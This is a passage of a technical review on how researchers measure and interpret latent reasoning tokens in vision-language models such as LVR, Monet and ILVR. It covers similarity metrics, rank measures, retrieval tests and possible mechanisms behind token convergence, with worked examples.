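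Dominant dimensions cause a worse problem. In XLNet's final layer, Timkey and van Schijndel found one dimension with an average value of 180, while the other 767 averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. On a heatmap with a linear scale from 0 to 180, a typical difference in any of those 767 dimensions would span less than half a percent of the colour range. The dominant dimension would appear as a bright stripe, and two tokens could look identical even if they differed in all the others.

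Wang and colleagues take the sparse, structured heatmaps of problems that Render-of-Thought solved as a sign that the latent tokens encode specific features of the training pictures. But a few dominant dimensions would make the heatmap of almost any span sparse, including a span of dummy tokens. Plotting a heatmap of dummy tokens on the same colour scale would help to distinguish the two explanations.

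A heatmap's resolution can also hide changes in single dimensions. When a heatmap 600 pixels wide displays 3,584 dimensions, each pixel column represents about six of them, and the program averages them or skips some. Standardising each dimension first, or plotting the difference between each token and the one before it, makes small changes easier to see but doesn't show whether the model uses them.

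### Mean, variance and norm

Summary statistics describe each latent token with a few numbers, which researchers plot against position. For a token $z$ with $d$ numbers, the mean is $m = (z_1 + \dots + z_d)/d$ and the variance is the average of $(z_j - m)^2$. The norm follows from these two:

$$\lVert z\rVert^2 = d\,(m^2 + \text{variance}).$$

If the mean and variance level off, the norm has to level off too. Three flat curves therefore count as two observations.

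None of these statistics depends on the order of a vector's entries. The vectors (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) both have mean 1, variance 1.5 and norm $\sqrt{10}$, yet they are perpendicular. A span that alternated between them would have constant statistics even though its content changed completely at every step.

In *MoLE*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that the order of the numbers in a vector matters. MoLE gives a vision-language model eight extra vectors, which are learned as inputs rather than generated one at a time and fed back. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the numbers inside each vector, its mean, variance and norm stayed the same, but accuracy fell substantially on average over five benchmarks. They caution that shuffled vectors may disrupt the model because they are unlike anything in its training, but the result still shows that vectors with the same statistics can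 affect accuracy differently.

The architecture can also keep these statistics flat. CODI normalises its latent tokens, which holds the spread of their values nearly constant whatever they encode. Other models also have normalisation layers. Before treating a stable norm as a sign that reasoning has finished, a researcher would need to check whether the architecture allows the norm to change.

Variance within a token is also sensitive to dominant dimensions. In the XLNet example, where one of the 768 values is 180, the variance is about 43, and the other 767 dimensions contribute only about 0.6 of it. The rise in variance that Wang and colleagues report on failed problems could therefore come from a single dimension.

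Some studies average all the latent tokens of a span into one vector and compare these averages between inputs. This averaging, called mean pooling, hides changes at single positions. Suppose a span has eight identical tokens, and a different image rotates one of them by 90 degrees without changing the rest. The cosine between the old and new averages is $7/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.99.

For the LVR model on BLINK, Xiao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between questions of the same task and 0.991 between questions of different tasks. These two values look the same on a heatmap with the usual colour scale. Yet a linear probe identified the task from the pooled vector with 99.9% accuracy, so the small differences in angle contained information about the task.

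### Effective rank and participation ratio

Cosine compares vectors in pairs. Effective rank describes a whole collection, by estimating how many directions it really varies in. The calculation starts with the variance along each principal direction, which we can write as $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ from largest to smallest. One version counts how many directions together account for 90%, 95% or 99% of the total variance. Another is the participation ratio,

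$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}.$$

The ratio is $n$ when $n$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and it is close to 1 when a single direction has nearly all the variance.

Xiao and colleagues calculated both for the LVR model. They compared its latent tokens with image embeddings on BLINK and on Visual-CoT, a set of questions with marked image regions. The rows for last latent tokens use only the final token of each span.

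| Data set | Vectors | Directions for 90% | Directions for 99% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | Image embeddings | 428 | 1,697 | 54.3 |
| BLINK | Latent tokens | 4 | 24 | 2.6 |
| BLINK | Last latent tokens | 2 | 17 | 1.4 |
| Visual-CoT | Image embeddings | 404 | 1,641 | 58.6 |
| Visual-CoT | Latent tokens | 51 | 909 | 5.7 |
| Visual-CoT | Last latent tokens | 36 | 414 | 5.7 |

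On BLINK, the latent tokens vary in far fewer directions than the image embeddings they were trained to resemble, which is evidence against the idea that they reproduce the variety of those embeddings. Sample size doesn't explain the gap, because the analysis included 11,152 latent tokens, enough to detect variation in hundreds of directions. The comparison pools all the tokens, so it doesn't show whether variation is low within spans or between questions. Each question contributes only one last latent token, so comparing those tokens measures variation between questions alone. Their ratio of 1.4 means that the last tokens of 697 questions differ mostly along one direction.

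The participation ratio gives little weight to directions with low variance. If one direction has variance 100 and twenty others have variance 1 each, the ratio is $120^2/10{,}020$, or about 1.4, although it takes nine directions to reach 90% of the variance. Similarly, the latent tokens on Visual-CoT have a ratio of only 5.7 but need 909 directions to reach 99%. The breadth of the latent tokens also depends on the data set, which the BLINK ratio of 2.6 does not show on its own.

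Low-rank vectors can also carry a lot of information. Vectors spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of exactly 2, no matter how many distinct vectors there are. The answer to a four-option multiple-choice question takes only two bits, which a single direction can encode even if it accounts for just 1% of the variance.

The comparison with image embeddings does not test whether rogue dimensions explain the latent tokens' low participation ratios. Latent tokens, unlike image embeddings, are last-layer hidden states, and rogue dimensions could lower the ratio for any such states, including those for ordinary text. Ethayarajh corrected for this effect in a related measure, the share of variance along the first principal direction, by subtracting the share found for random words. Xiao and colleagues give no rank figures for dummy tokens or text, so their low ratios lack the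 controls that make their cosine figures informative.

### Similarity figures from different papers

Similarity scores from different papers may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues square the cosine for every pair of latent vectors, average the squares over all pairs and layers, and multiply by 100. On that scale, a cosine of 0.89 in every pair scores 79, and a cosine of 0.48 scores 23. Squaring also removes the sign, so opposite vectors score the same as identical ones. Averaging over layers combines the last layer's hidden states, which most other studies examine, with those of all earlier layers.

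Liu and colleagues pair this score with a measure of how differently the latent vectors distribute their attention over the image. This attention diversity describes where the vectors take information from, and it can be high even when the vectors share a large component that keeps their cosine similarities close to 1. In their experiment the two measures agree, since MoLE has the lowest similarity and the highest attention diversity of the methods compared.

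The same raw value can also mean different things in different models. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a cosine of 0.8 between sentences corresponds to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one text encoder and 0.189 with another. The ranking of pairs by similarity is more reliable than the values. Latent tokens have no human ratings to calibrate against, so baselines such as dummy tokens and ordinary text are more important. A threshold like "above 0.95 means saturated" would need a separate justification for each model.

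Papers also use "cosine similarity" for a comparison between each latent token and its target embedding. This measures how well the model learned its training target, and it can be high or low whether or not the span saturates. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) tested whether it predicts accuracy by training five versions of LVR on the same three-billion-parameter model, with the same data and number of steps. The correlation between cosine similarity to the target and accuracy on V\* was −0.94, so versions that matched their targets more closely tended to answer less accurately.

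That correlation depends on the two versions, out of five, that divide the latent span into stages. Both had cosines of about 0.77 and scored 57.1%. The other three had cosines between 0.46 and 0.56 and scored between 69.6% and 71.7%. Of those three, the version with the lowest cosine also had the lowest accuracy. The experiment shows that a version can match the target closely and still answer poorly, but five versions are too few to establish that a closer match generally makes answers worse.

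## How similar latent tokens are across positions and inputs

Papers on latent visual reasoning use "collapse" for three patterns: saturation within one span, near-identical tokens at a given position across different inputs (cross-example similarity), and tokens that lie far from their target embeddings. A model can show one pattern without the others. For example, if each letter stands for a token's direction, a model that produces AAAA for one question and BBBB for another saturates, but its tokens still depend on the question, while a model that produces ABCD for both has tokens that vary along the span but don't depend on the question.

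### Positions within one span

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning* (February 2026), Li and colleagues measured saturation in LVR, Monet and Mirage. For LVR and Monet, they drew 100 questions evenly from five benchmarks, which cover small details, printed text, tables and real-world scenes. Mirage's published version handles only one kind of task, so they gave it route-planning puzzles with obstacles such as frozen lakes. They discarded any run without a valid latent span, compared all the tokens within each remaining span, and averaged the results across runs.

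In all three models, the latent tokens converge as the span goes on. LVR's converge as early as the second step, while Monet's are distinct for the first few steps and gradually become alike by the fifth. The hidden states of the first 16 tokens of ordinary text, compared in the same way, are far less similar.

Given this timing, it seems unlikely that saturation marks the end of the reasoning, because LVR would have to finish after a step or two on questions as different as reading a table and finding a small object. Li and colleagues averaged right and wrong answers together, so their results can't show whether saturation accompanies failure.

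In May 2026, Viveiros and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent token and the next in LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn, using 300 questions from Visual-CoT. In every model, neighbouring tokens grew more alike along the span. This shows only that the steps between tokens get smaller, but Li and colleagues compared all pairs of positions in LVR and Monet, and their results agree with the finding.

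Viveiros and colleagues also ran the calculation on the target embeddings, which Wang and colleagues did not report doing for Render-of-Thought. In LVR, ILVR and LanteRn, the similarity between neighbouring targets is lower and stays about the same along the span, so these models did not learn saturation by copying saturated targets. Monet's targets do grow more alike. Viveiros and colleagues suggest that this may be because the targets are latent tokens that an earlier version of the model generated one after another. Monet could therefore have learned some of its saturation from its targets.

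### The same position across inputs

To measure similarity across examples, Li and colleagues compared the latent tokens at a given position between every pair of runs. The tokens were highly similar, and more so at later positions. They report that even tokens from different tasks were highly similar, whereas tokens that strongly reflected the task would have formed separate blocks in their plots, which grouped questions by task. Mirage's tokens were barely distinct at any position, while some of LVR's stayed partly distinct even late in the span.

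Li and colleagues made the same comparison for text tokens, image tokens and the model's hidden state after the input, and found low similarity in each case. The hidden state is the closest control. Chat formats usually end a prompt with the same fixed tokens, so the immediate input to this state is probably identical in every run, yet the state differs from question to question. A shared opening marker alone is therefore unlikely to make latent tokens alike.

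They conclude that the latent tokens encode little about the image or the question and do not reflect even coarse differences between tasks. The claim about tasks is too strong for LVR, since the probe by Xiao and colleagues identified the task almost perfectly.

Viveiros and colleagues put numbers on cross-example similarity. They joined all the latent tokens of a span end to end into one long vector and took the cosine between the long vectors of different questions. If every token has the same length, this gives

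$$\cos(Z, Z') = \frac{1}{K}\big[\cos(z_1, z'_1) + \dots + \cos(z_K, z'_K)\big],$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ are two spans of $K$ tokens. The measure compares each position with the same position in the other span and averages the results. It hides less than mean pooling does: when one of eight identical tokens turns by 90 degrees, the cosine falls to 0.875 instead of 0.99.

| Model | Average cosine among generated spans | Average cosine among targets |
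|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| LanteRn | 0.97–0.98 | 0.60 |
| Monet | 0.91 | 0.96 |

These values correspond to angles between a typical span and the average direction of the whole set. For a large set of vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is close to the square of the average cosine with that direction. A value of 0.98 therefore corresponds to about 8 degrees, and 0.22 to about 62 degrees. LanteRn's spans for 300 questions point in nearly the same direction, while LVR's targets for the same questions spread widely.

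Monet is the exception because its targets are even more alike than its generated tokens. A model that reproduced the targets perfectly would score 0.96, so Monet's 0.91 can't count as a loss of variety. Without the targets column, Monet would seem to have collapsed further than LVR.

The targets of Monet, the exception, are last-layer hidden states, the same kind of vector as its latent tokens. The targets of LVR, ILVR and LanteRn come from image features, which may lack a large common part that last-layer hidden states share. Some of the gap between the two columns for these three models could reflect this difference. The difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since training pushed these models towards the image features, and a model that had learned to match them would also have matched their spread.

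How much the targets vary also depends on the images. Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where the vision encoder produces similar representations for all the helper images. The average cosine similarity among targets rose to 0.90, and among generated spans it was again 0.98. That 0.98 is much stronger evidence of lost variety on Visual-CoT, where the targets average 0.60, than on these puzzles.

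### Small edits to one image

Two benchmark questions usually differ in image, wording and answer. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* describes a narrower test that keeps the question fixed and changes one detail of the image. Xiao and colleagues made 512 pairs of images for each of four edits: changing a colour, removing an object, swapping a shape and swapping positions. The correct answer changes in 81% to 86% of the pairs, depending on the edit. They averaged LVR's latent tokens over each span and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the averages for the original and edited images.

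The largest of the four distances is below 0.0005. Other measurements from the same paper give a sense of scale. The last column converts each distance to an angle.

| Change to the input | Cosine distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| None, repeated run | 0.00000003 | 0.01° |
| Blur and jitter | 0.00005–0.00012 | 0.6–0.9° |
| Colour change | 0.00016 | 1.0° |
| Position swap | 0.00016 | 1.0° |
| Shape swap | 0.00025 | 1.3° |
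| Object removal | 0.00045 | 1.7° |
| Brightness, contrast, rotation and cropping | 0.00082 | 2.3° |
| Another question from the same task | 0.0040 | 5.1° |
| A question from another task | 0.0093 | 7.8° |

The response to the edits is thousands of times larger than the difference between repeated runs, so it isn't just noise. But an edit that changes the answer moves LVR's average latent token less than adjusting the brightness and cropping the picture does. The rows come from different tests and possibly different images, so only the rough sizes are comparable. Even so, the ordering suggests that LVR's tokens respond more to a scene's overall appearance than to the detail that decides the answer.

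Averaging over positions may hide larger changes in individual tokens. If a span has 16 tokens of equal length and the same direction, and an edit turns only one of them, that token would have to turn by about 28 degrees to move the average by 1.7 degrees. The cosine between its directions before and after the edit would then be 0.88. Opposite changes at two positions could cancel out completely in the average.

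Xiao and colleagues acknowledged the problem and measured how much each position varies between questions. In LVR, the most variable positions stand out from the rest by only 0.01 on their scale, compared with 0.02 in Monet and 0.07 in ReaLVR, a model they trained to preserve the relevant part of the image. LVR's variation between questions is therefore not concentrated in a few positions, but they did not report the same breakdown for the edited pairs.

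ReaLVR's average latent token moves by 0.13 to 0.34 on the same edits, or about 30 to 49 degrees. So feeding hidden states back into a model, or averaging them, does not always produce near-zero distances.

LVR changed its answer in only 6% to 13% of the pairs. These rates match the counts from a test that Xiao and colleagues ran as a conversation. The model first answered a question about the original image, then saw the edited image with its earlier answer still in view, which could have encouraged it to repeat that answer. The format can't be the whole explanation, because in pairs where the correct answer had changed, a comparison model without a latent span changed its answer 59% to 64% of the time, compared with 6% to 15% for LVR. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they measured the distances in the same conversations. If they did, the first image and answer would have been in the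 context for the second span, which could have made the two spans more alike.

### Latent tokens against their targets

A latent token could resemble other latent tokens and still lie closest to its own target. Viveiros and colleagues tested this with retrieval. For each question, they ranked the targets of all 300 questions by their cosine similarity to the span that a model generated, and counted how often the right target came first, in the top five or in the top ten. A random ranking would put it first 0.3% of the time and in the top ten 3.3% of the time.

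| Model | First | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.3% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| LVR | 3.3% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| LanteRn, before reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| LanteRn, after | 0.3% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Monet, before reinforcement learning | 1.0% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Monet, after | 2.0% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Random ranking | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

Retrieval is poor for every model, but the top-ten rates are all above chance. LVR ranks the correct target first for about ten questions, compared with one expected by chance. Its latent tokens therefore retain some information about the particular image, but far too little to identify it reliably. On the Tetris-like puzzles, LanteRn's retrieval was no better than chance.

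Retrieval is more informative than average similarity for a model like Monet, where all the cosines may be high, because it depends only on how the targets rank. A cosine of 0.30 with the right target is enough if every other target scores 0.29. But this also makes Monet's result harder to interpret. When the targets have an average cosine of 0.96, they differ so little that slight errors in a generated span can change their ranking.

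A component shared across outputs can also spoil the ranking. Suppose the targets are $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, and a model adds the constant vector $(0, 5)$ to a perfect copy of each. It produces $(1, 5)$ for $A$ and $(0, 6)$ for $B$. The first output has a cosine of 0.20 with $A$ and 0.98 with $B$, so $B$ ranks first for both outputs. Retrieval is at chance, but subtracting the average of the two outputs from each would allow both to be matched correctly. Viveiros and colleagues describe their ranking in terms of raw cosines, so a low score shows that the tokens don't resemble their own targets more than other targets, but a classifier might still be able to extract the information.

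Another reported measure is the share of comparisons in which a generated span is closer to an unrelated generated span than to its own target. This share is at least 99% for every model. For LVR, it adds little to the averages. Two of its generated spans have an average cosine of 0.85, while a latent token and its target have a cosine below 0.5, so the unrelated span will nearly always be closer. A constant difference between hidden states and image features would produce the same result.

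LVR's latent tokens are only weakly similar to the image embeddings they were trained to match, even at the start of the span. In free-running generation, the average cosine similarity is 0.48 at the first position, 0.50 at the second and 0.43 at the seventh. The decline coincides with growing similarity between neighbouring tokens, but most of the mismatch is already present at the first position, where no earlier latent token could have introduced an error. Xiao and colleagues also found weak similarity for LVR over spans of 16 tokens, with lower averages of 0.29 on Visual-CoT and 0.21 on BLINK.

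### Models whose tokens vary with the input

High cross-example similarity is common in these models but not universal. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MVH, a model designed to give latent tokens a good chance of storing visual content. Half of its training targets cover the whole image, with one average over all the patches and one over each cell of a three-by-three grid. The other half come from patches chosen for their relevance to the question.

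Guo and colleagues collected latent tokens for 100 questions from V\* and compared them at each position. The average cosine similarity was 0.68 for MVH and 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet. Similarity evidently also depends on the questions and the model version, since Viveiros and colleagues measured 0.91 for Monet and 0.82 for ILVR on Visual-CoT.

MVH's tokens also differ by position, as its designers intended. Tokens from the same half of the span are on average 1.13 times as similar as tokens from different halves. Guo and colleagues also asked three to five questions about each of 20 images. Across questions, the tokens for the whole picture were 1.12 times as similar as the tokens for relevant patches. The ratios were near 1 for ILVR and Monet, which don't divide their tokens into these roles. Both differences in MVH are modest, but the second could only arise from a change of question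 if the tokens respond to the wording.

The contrast between MVH and ILVR depends on ILVR's training stage. In the paper's appendix, Guo and colleagues found that ILVR's latent tokens varied strongly between inputs after the first of its two stages. The tokens became nearly uniform only after the second stage, which relaxes the match with image features, so the figure of 0.96 to 0.97 seems to describe ILVR's final version. MVH's latent tokens stayed varied through reinforcement learning, during which an extra loss term kept them close to those of the earlier stage.

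Latent tokens can vary between inputs without being close to image embeddings. Guo and colleagues compared each latent token with the embedded image patches and averaged the five highest cosine similarities. The average was about 0.55 for ILVR after its first stage and 0.27 after its second, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for MVH and 0.07 for Monet. MVH's tokens vary far more than those of the final ILVR, yet they are less similar to the image patches.

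More varied tokens also don't lead to much higher accuracy. MVH's final version scores 83.2% on V\*, against 82.2% for Monet and 80.6% for ILVR. In the group's replacement tests, MVH's answers depended little on the content of its tokens, even though the tokens are varied.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) give another counterexample in *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*. Their model, RIS, learns to locate a relevant region of the image with each supervised latent token and to match a description of that region. They report that RIS's latent spans are diverse and depend on the task, while those of LVR and Monet are highly similar across questions.

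As part of their evidence, Cui and colleagues plot how the hidden state moves during a run. They combined the hidden states of the original and trained models with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, and kept the two directions along which this collection varies most. LVR's and Monet's paths form dense bundles, away from the region that the original model uses. But because the collection mixes such different kinds of vectors, the two directions may mostly reflect the differences between the kinds. Latent tokens that differed only in other directions would overlap in the plot, so the bundles alone can't establish that the paths are the same in the full space.

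### A tight cluster, read two ways

Cui and colleagues interpret these dense bundles as a sign that the latent tokens contain little information specific to the question. *A\*-Thought-V2* instead interprets a compact cluster as a sign of structured compression, in which the model has organised its reasoning into a small region of the space.

The distances between points are equally consistent with both views. If we took a widely spread set of latent tokens and shrank each one's deviation from their average to a hundredth of its size, the plot would become a tight cluster and all the cosines would approach 1. Each input would still have its own point, in the same arrangement, and a classifier that rescaled the points could separate them just as well. But the plot could look identical if every input landed on the same point with a little random noise around it, and then the distinctions between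 inputs would be lost.

To support the compression reading, researchers would need to recover the differences between inputs from the clustered tokens. For LVR, a probe can recover the task, but raw cosine similarity rarely identifies the individual target. Compression also implies that the model can use the stored information. Researchers can't determine this from the cluster's shape, which is the same whether a later layer amplifies the small deviations or ignores them.

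## Why later latent tokens might converge

Later latent tokens may become alike because the model has finished its reasoning, but four other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The repeated update may converge on its own, the training loss may favour an average, errors may build up along the latent span, or the model may be preparing to end the span. Several of these can operate at once, but they differ in when the tokens should converge, where they should end up, and how they should respond to an intervention.

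### Finished reasoning

A model that finishes reasoning before its fixed span of latent tokens ends could copy its result through the remaining tokens until the answer begins. Wang and colleagues interpret the plateau in Render-of-Thought in roughly this way. If this explanation is right, the plateau should begin later on problems that need more steps. LVR and Monet converge early, which fits the explanation poorly, although averaging over many questions could hide differences in timing.

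If the model holds a result steady, that result should also survive extra latent tokens. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8k-Aug peaked at 37.8% with 32 latent tokens, then fell to 36.2% with 64, 34.6% with 128 and 32.1% with 256. Answering immediately scores 26.2%, so the method loses about half of its advantage at the longest span. Either the result decays as the span goes on, or the model has trouble answering after a span of unfamiliar length.

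### A repeated update that settles

Some calculations settle down when repeated, whatever they compute. Suppose that a latent token has only two numbers, and that the model produces the next token by halving the current one and adding a vector $c$ that depends on the image and question:

$$z_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2} z_k + c.$$

The vector $z^{\ast} = 2c$ stays the same under this update, so it is a fixed point. Subtracting $z^{\ast} = \tfrac{1}{2} z^{\ast} + c$ from the update gives

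$$z_{k+1} - z^{\ast} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_k - z^{\ast}).$$

The distance to the fixed point halves at every step, from any starting point. An update that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction. The table shows the steps for two questions that both start from (8, 0), with $c = (0, 4)$ for question A and $c = (0, -4)$ for question B.

| Step | Token for A | Token for B | Cosine with the previous token | Cosine between A and B |
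|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | (4, −4) | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 6) | (2, −6) | 0.89 | −0.80 |
| 3 | (1, 7) | (1, −7) | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| 4 | (0.5, 7.5) | (0.5, −7.5) | 0.997 | −0.99 |

Both spans saturate, but towards opposite vectors, (0, 8) and (0, −8). Saturation therefore doesn't imply that different inputs produce identical tokens.

The latent states for the two questions remain different because $c$ carries information about the input at every step. If $c$ were the same for every question and the input only set the starting vector, every span would approach the same point. After eight steps, only 0.4% of the original difference between two questions would remain. A real model can read the image and question at each latent position, so a contraction does not necessarily erase that information, though the model may still make little use of it. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*,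 Xiao and colleagues averaged LVR's attention over 200 high-resolution examples and found that its latent positions attended only weakly to the relevant part of the image.

The strength of the contraction also matters. If each step left 90% of the distance instead of half, 43% would remain after eight steps, and a short span would not look saturated.

In a real model, each latent token depends on all earlier positions, so the update is closer to $z_{k+1} = f(x, z_1, \dots, z_k)$. Because the context grows with every step, a single fixed update doesn't describe the process. The tokens can still converge if each addition to the context changes the update less, for example because new tokens nearly repeat old ones. A researcher could test for contraction by slightly altering one latent token and checking whether the effect shrinks at later positions.

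### Convergence in recurrent-depth models

Repeated updates are easier to study in recurrent-depth (or looped) models, which pass the state at each text position through the same block of layers several times before predicting a word. These models are only an analogy for latent spans, because each pass overwrites the state, whereas each step of a latent span adds a new position.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 school arithmetic problems and measured how far each layer's output was from its value after 128 passes. The outputs settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to looping, but kept drifting in Ouro. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports the same settling in Huginn and four sizes of Parcae across 1,000 text sequences.

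The three models that settled all use input injection, meaning they receive the embedded text again at every pass, and Ouro does not. The injected text plays the role of $c$ in the worked example. Blayney and colleagues tested models with random weights and found that most designs approached a fixed point with input injection, and none did without it. These models had learned nothing, so their convergence can't have marked the end of any reasoning.

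Blayney and colleagues also examined the part of the update that multiplies the current state. That part settles only if its spectral radius, the factor by which each multiplication can stretch a vector in the long run, is below 1. The spectral radius is 0.5 in the worked example, and they measured values from 0.45 to 0.52 in three models converted to looping.

One of the random designs without injection only appeared to converge. Its states grew longer at every pass, so each update changed their direction less, and the cosine similarities between successive states were high even though the model was unstable. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a state of length 20, for example, gives a cosine of 0.999 between the old and new states. Blayney and colleagues call this an "illusion of convergence". Plotting the norms of latent tokens beside their similarity matrix would reveal this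 effect.

Converged states can carry a lot of information about the input. According to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), injecting the input at every pass and starting from random noise push a model towards a fixed point that depends on the input, while a model without injection can drift away from it. Huginn also starts from noise, so its final states get all their information about the text through injection. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which later words could read only the final states of earlier words, not those from intermediate passes. Huginn's arithmetic accuracy barely changed, but Ouro's collapsed.

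Huang and colleagues also prove that a position's state converges to a fixed point if the context it receives from earlier positions converges, the update is a contraction for every version of that context, and small changes in the context have proportionally small effects. The final context determines the fixed point. The proof assumes that the context doesn't depend on the state being updated. This assumption fails in a latent span, where each latent token becomes part of the context for the next, so the proof doesn't show that latent spans must converge.

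Whether a looped model settles also depends on how it was trained. Huang and colleagues trained models with five passes and then ran them with 64. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose by more than 25% when training had adjusted the weights using all five passes, but by at most 2% when it had used only the last two.

### Telling a settled state from finished work

A contraction might also be how a model holds a finished result, so researchers need evidence from before the plateau to tell whether the model did any work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained 64 small looped models to perfect accuracy on inputs of the usual length. On longer inputs their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, but similarity between successive passes did not predict which models would succeed. Once a state reaches a fixed point, further passes leave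 it unchanged, so from then on a model that worked for a few passes and then idled looks the same as one that never worked in steps.

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring convergence time instead, which is the first pass after which the decoded output at a position stops changing. The model is probably using a shortcut or refining its whole answer at once if this time stays constant as inputs get longer, and working step by step if it grows in proportion to length. In one task, models were given a sequence of rearrangements of four objects and had to output the combined rearrangement at every position. Models that learned the task solved a roughly constant number of further positions per pass. Those trained with one pass per position solved exactly one more position per pass.

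These models show that a repeated update can finish a computation before the last pass. The extra passes sometimes reduced accuracy, though. One group solved 38% of the positions in 32-item inputs after 4 passes and 97% after 16, but only 78% after 48.

The equivalent test for a latent span would end it after each position in turn, let the model answer, and record the position at which the answer stops changing. If the model is finishing its work, that position should come later on harder problems. Saturation at the same position on every problem would favour another explanation.

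### Averaging over possible targets

Training with squared error can make a model produce an average when it can't predict the exact target. At one latent position, let $\mu$ be the average of all targets $z^{\ast}$ that remain possible given what the model has received. For any output $\hat z$, the expected loss is

$$E\lVert \hat z - z^{\ast}\rVert^2 = E\lVert (\hat z-\mu) + (\mu-z^{\ast})\rVert^2$$

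$$= \lVert \hat z-\mu\rVert^2 + E\lVert z^{\ast}-\mu\rVert^2.$$

The cross term disappears because $\mu-z^{\ast}$ averages to zero. Only the first term of the second line depends on the output, and it is smallest when $\hat z=\mu$. If the target is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), the best output is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither possible target.

Later targets may be harder to predict because they depend on earlier choices. In a rendered solution, one extra word near the start shifts all the letters after it, so a late position could correspond to many fragments of text. As the number of possible fragments grows, their average embedding approaches that of generic text on a white background. The average is then nearly the same across neighbouring positions and across different questions.

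A cosine loss has a similar effect. For targets of length 1, it favours the direction of their average but does not constrain the output's length. Squared error should also shrink the output. For example, the average of 16 equally likely, perpendicular targets of length 1 has length 0.25. If this explanation is right, later tokens should move towards the average target embedding and, with squared error, become shorter. Models without target embeddings should not show this effect.

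Figures from Viveiros and colleagues are consistent with LVR producing an average of its targets. The targets for different questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, so a model that always produced the average target for each position would have a similarity of about $\sqrt{0.22}$, or 0.47, to the correct target. LVR's latent tokens also average 0.47 over the first seven positions. This doesn't establish that they lie near the average target, and LVR's retrieval is slightly better than random, which shows that it keeps some specific information. The similarity is already 0.48 at the first position, so if LVR is averaging, it does so from the start of the span.

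Xiao and colleagues provide indirect evidence from ReaLVR, which trains latent tokens to move towards the relevant part of the image and away from parts of other images. When they removed the comparison with other images, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 63.7% to 62.1%. They attribute the drop to latent tokens moving towards generic image content, but they did not measure similarity in the version without the comparison.

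### Errors that build up along the span

When a model trained with teacher forcing generates its own latent tokens, errors in early tokens carry over to later ones. If each step adds an error of size 1 and passes on half of the accumulated error, the total approaches 2. If each step passes on all of it, the total can grow by 1 at every step.

This explains why tokens might move away from their targets, but not why they would become alike. For them to become alike, unfamiliar inputs would also have to push the model towards a common output. If they do, supplying correct earlier tokens should make the later tokens match their targets and differ from one another again.

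Viveiros and colleagues tested the first of these predictions by giving LVR the correct targets for the first few positions and letting it generate the rest. The table compares free-running generation with runs in which all earlier positions held correct targets. Each value is the cosine similarity between the latent token LVR produced and its target.

| Position | Free-running | All earlier targets supplied | Gain |
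|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.507 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.482 | 0.522 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0.539 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.469 | 0.520 | 0.051 |
| 6 | 0.449 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| 7 | 0.430 | 0.478 | 0.048 |

Supplying correct earlier tokens improves the match, so errors do accumulate, but the gain never exceeds about 0.05. The match also declines by almost the same amount after the fourth position in both cases, 0.058 in free-running generation and 0.061 with correct earlier tokens. Accumulated errors can't explain the second decline. Later targets may be harder to predict, which is a condition for the averaging explanation.

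Supplying the correct target at only the first position raised the match at the seventh by 0.021, nearly half of the gain from supplying correct targets at all six earlier positions. The effect of an early token therefore lasts, but this is weak evidence against a strong contraction, because the correct token stays in the context and can influence each later position directly.

Viveiros and colleagues conclude that accumulated errors partly cause neighbouring tokens to grow more similar. However, their experiment measures similarity to the targets, and they don't report whether the generated tokens became more varied when given a correct start.

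Xiao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with LVR spans of 16 latent tokens, and their figures seem to show a much larger benefit.

| Targets supplied | Cosine with targets, BLINK | Cosine with targets, Visual-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| First 4 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| First 8 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| All 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from including the supplied positions in the averages, since these match their targets by construction. With four targets supplied on BLINK, the total over 16 positions is $16 \times 0.422 = 6.75$. The supplied positions contribute 4, so the other twelve average $2.75/12$, or 0.23. With eight supplied, the remaining eight also average 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.32 for both cases on Visual-CoT. This assumes that the published figure is an average over positions. The gain at later positions may be somewhat larger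 than the calculation suggests, because the free-running figure includes the early ones.

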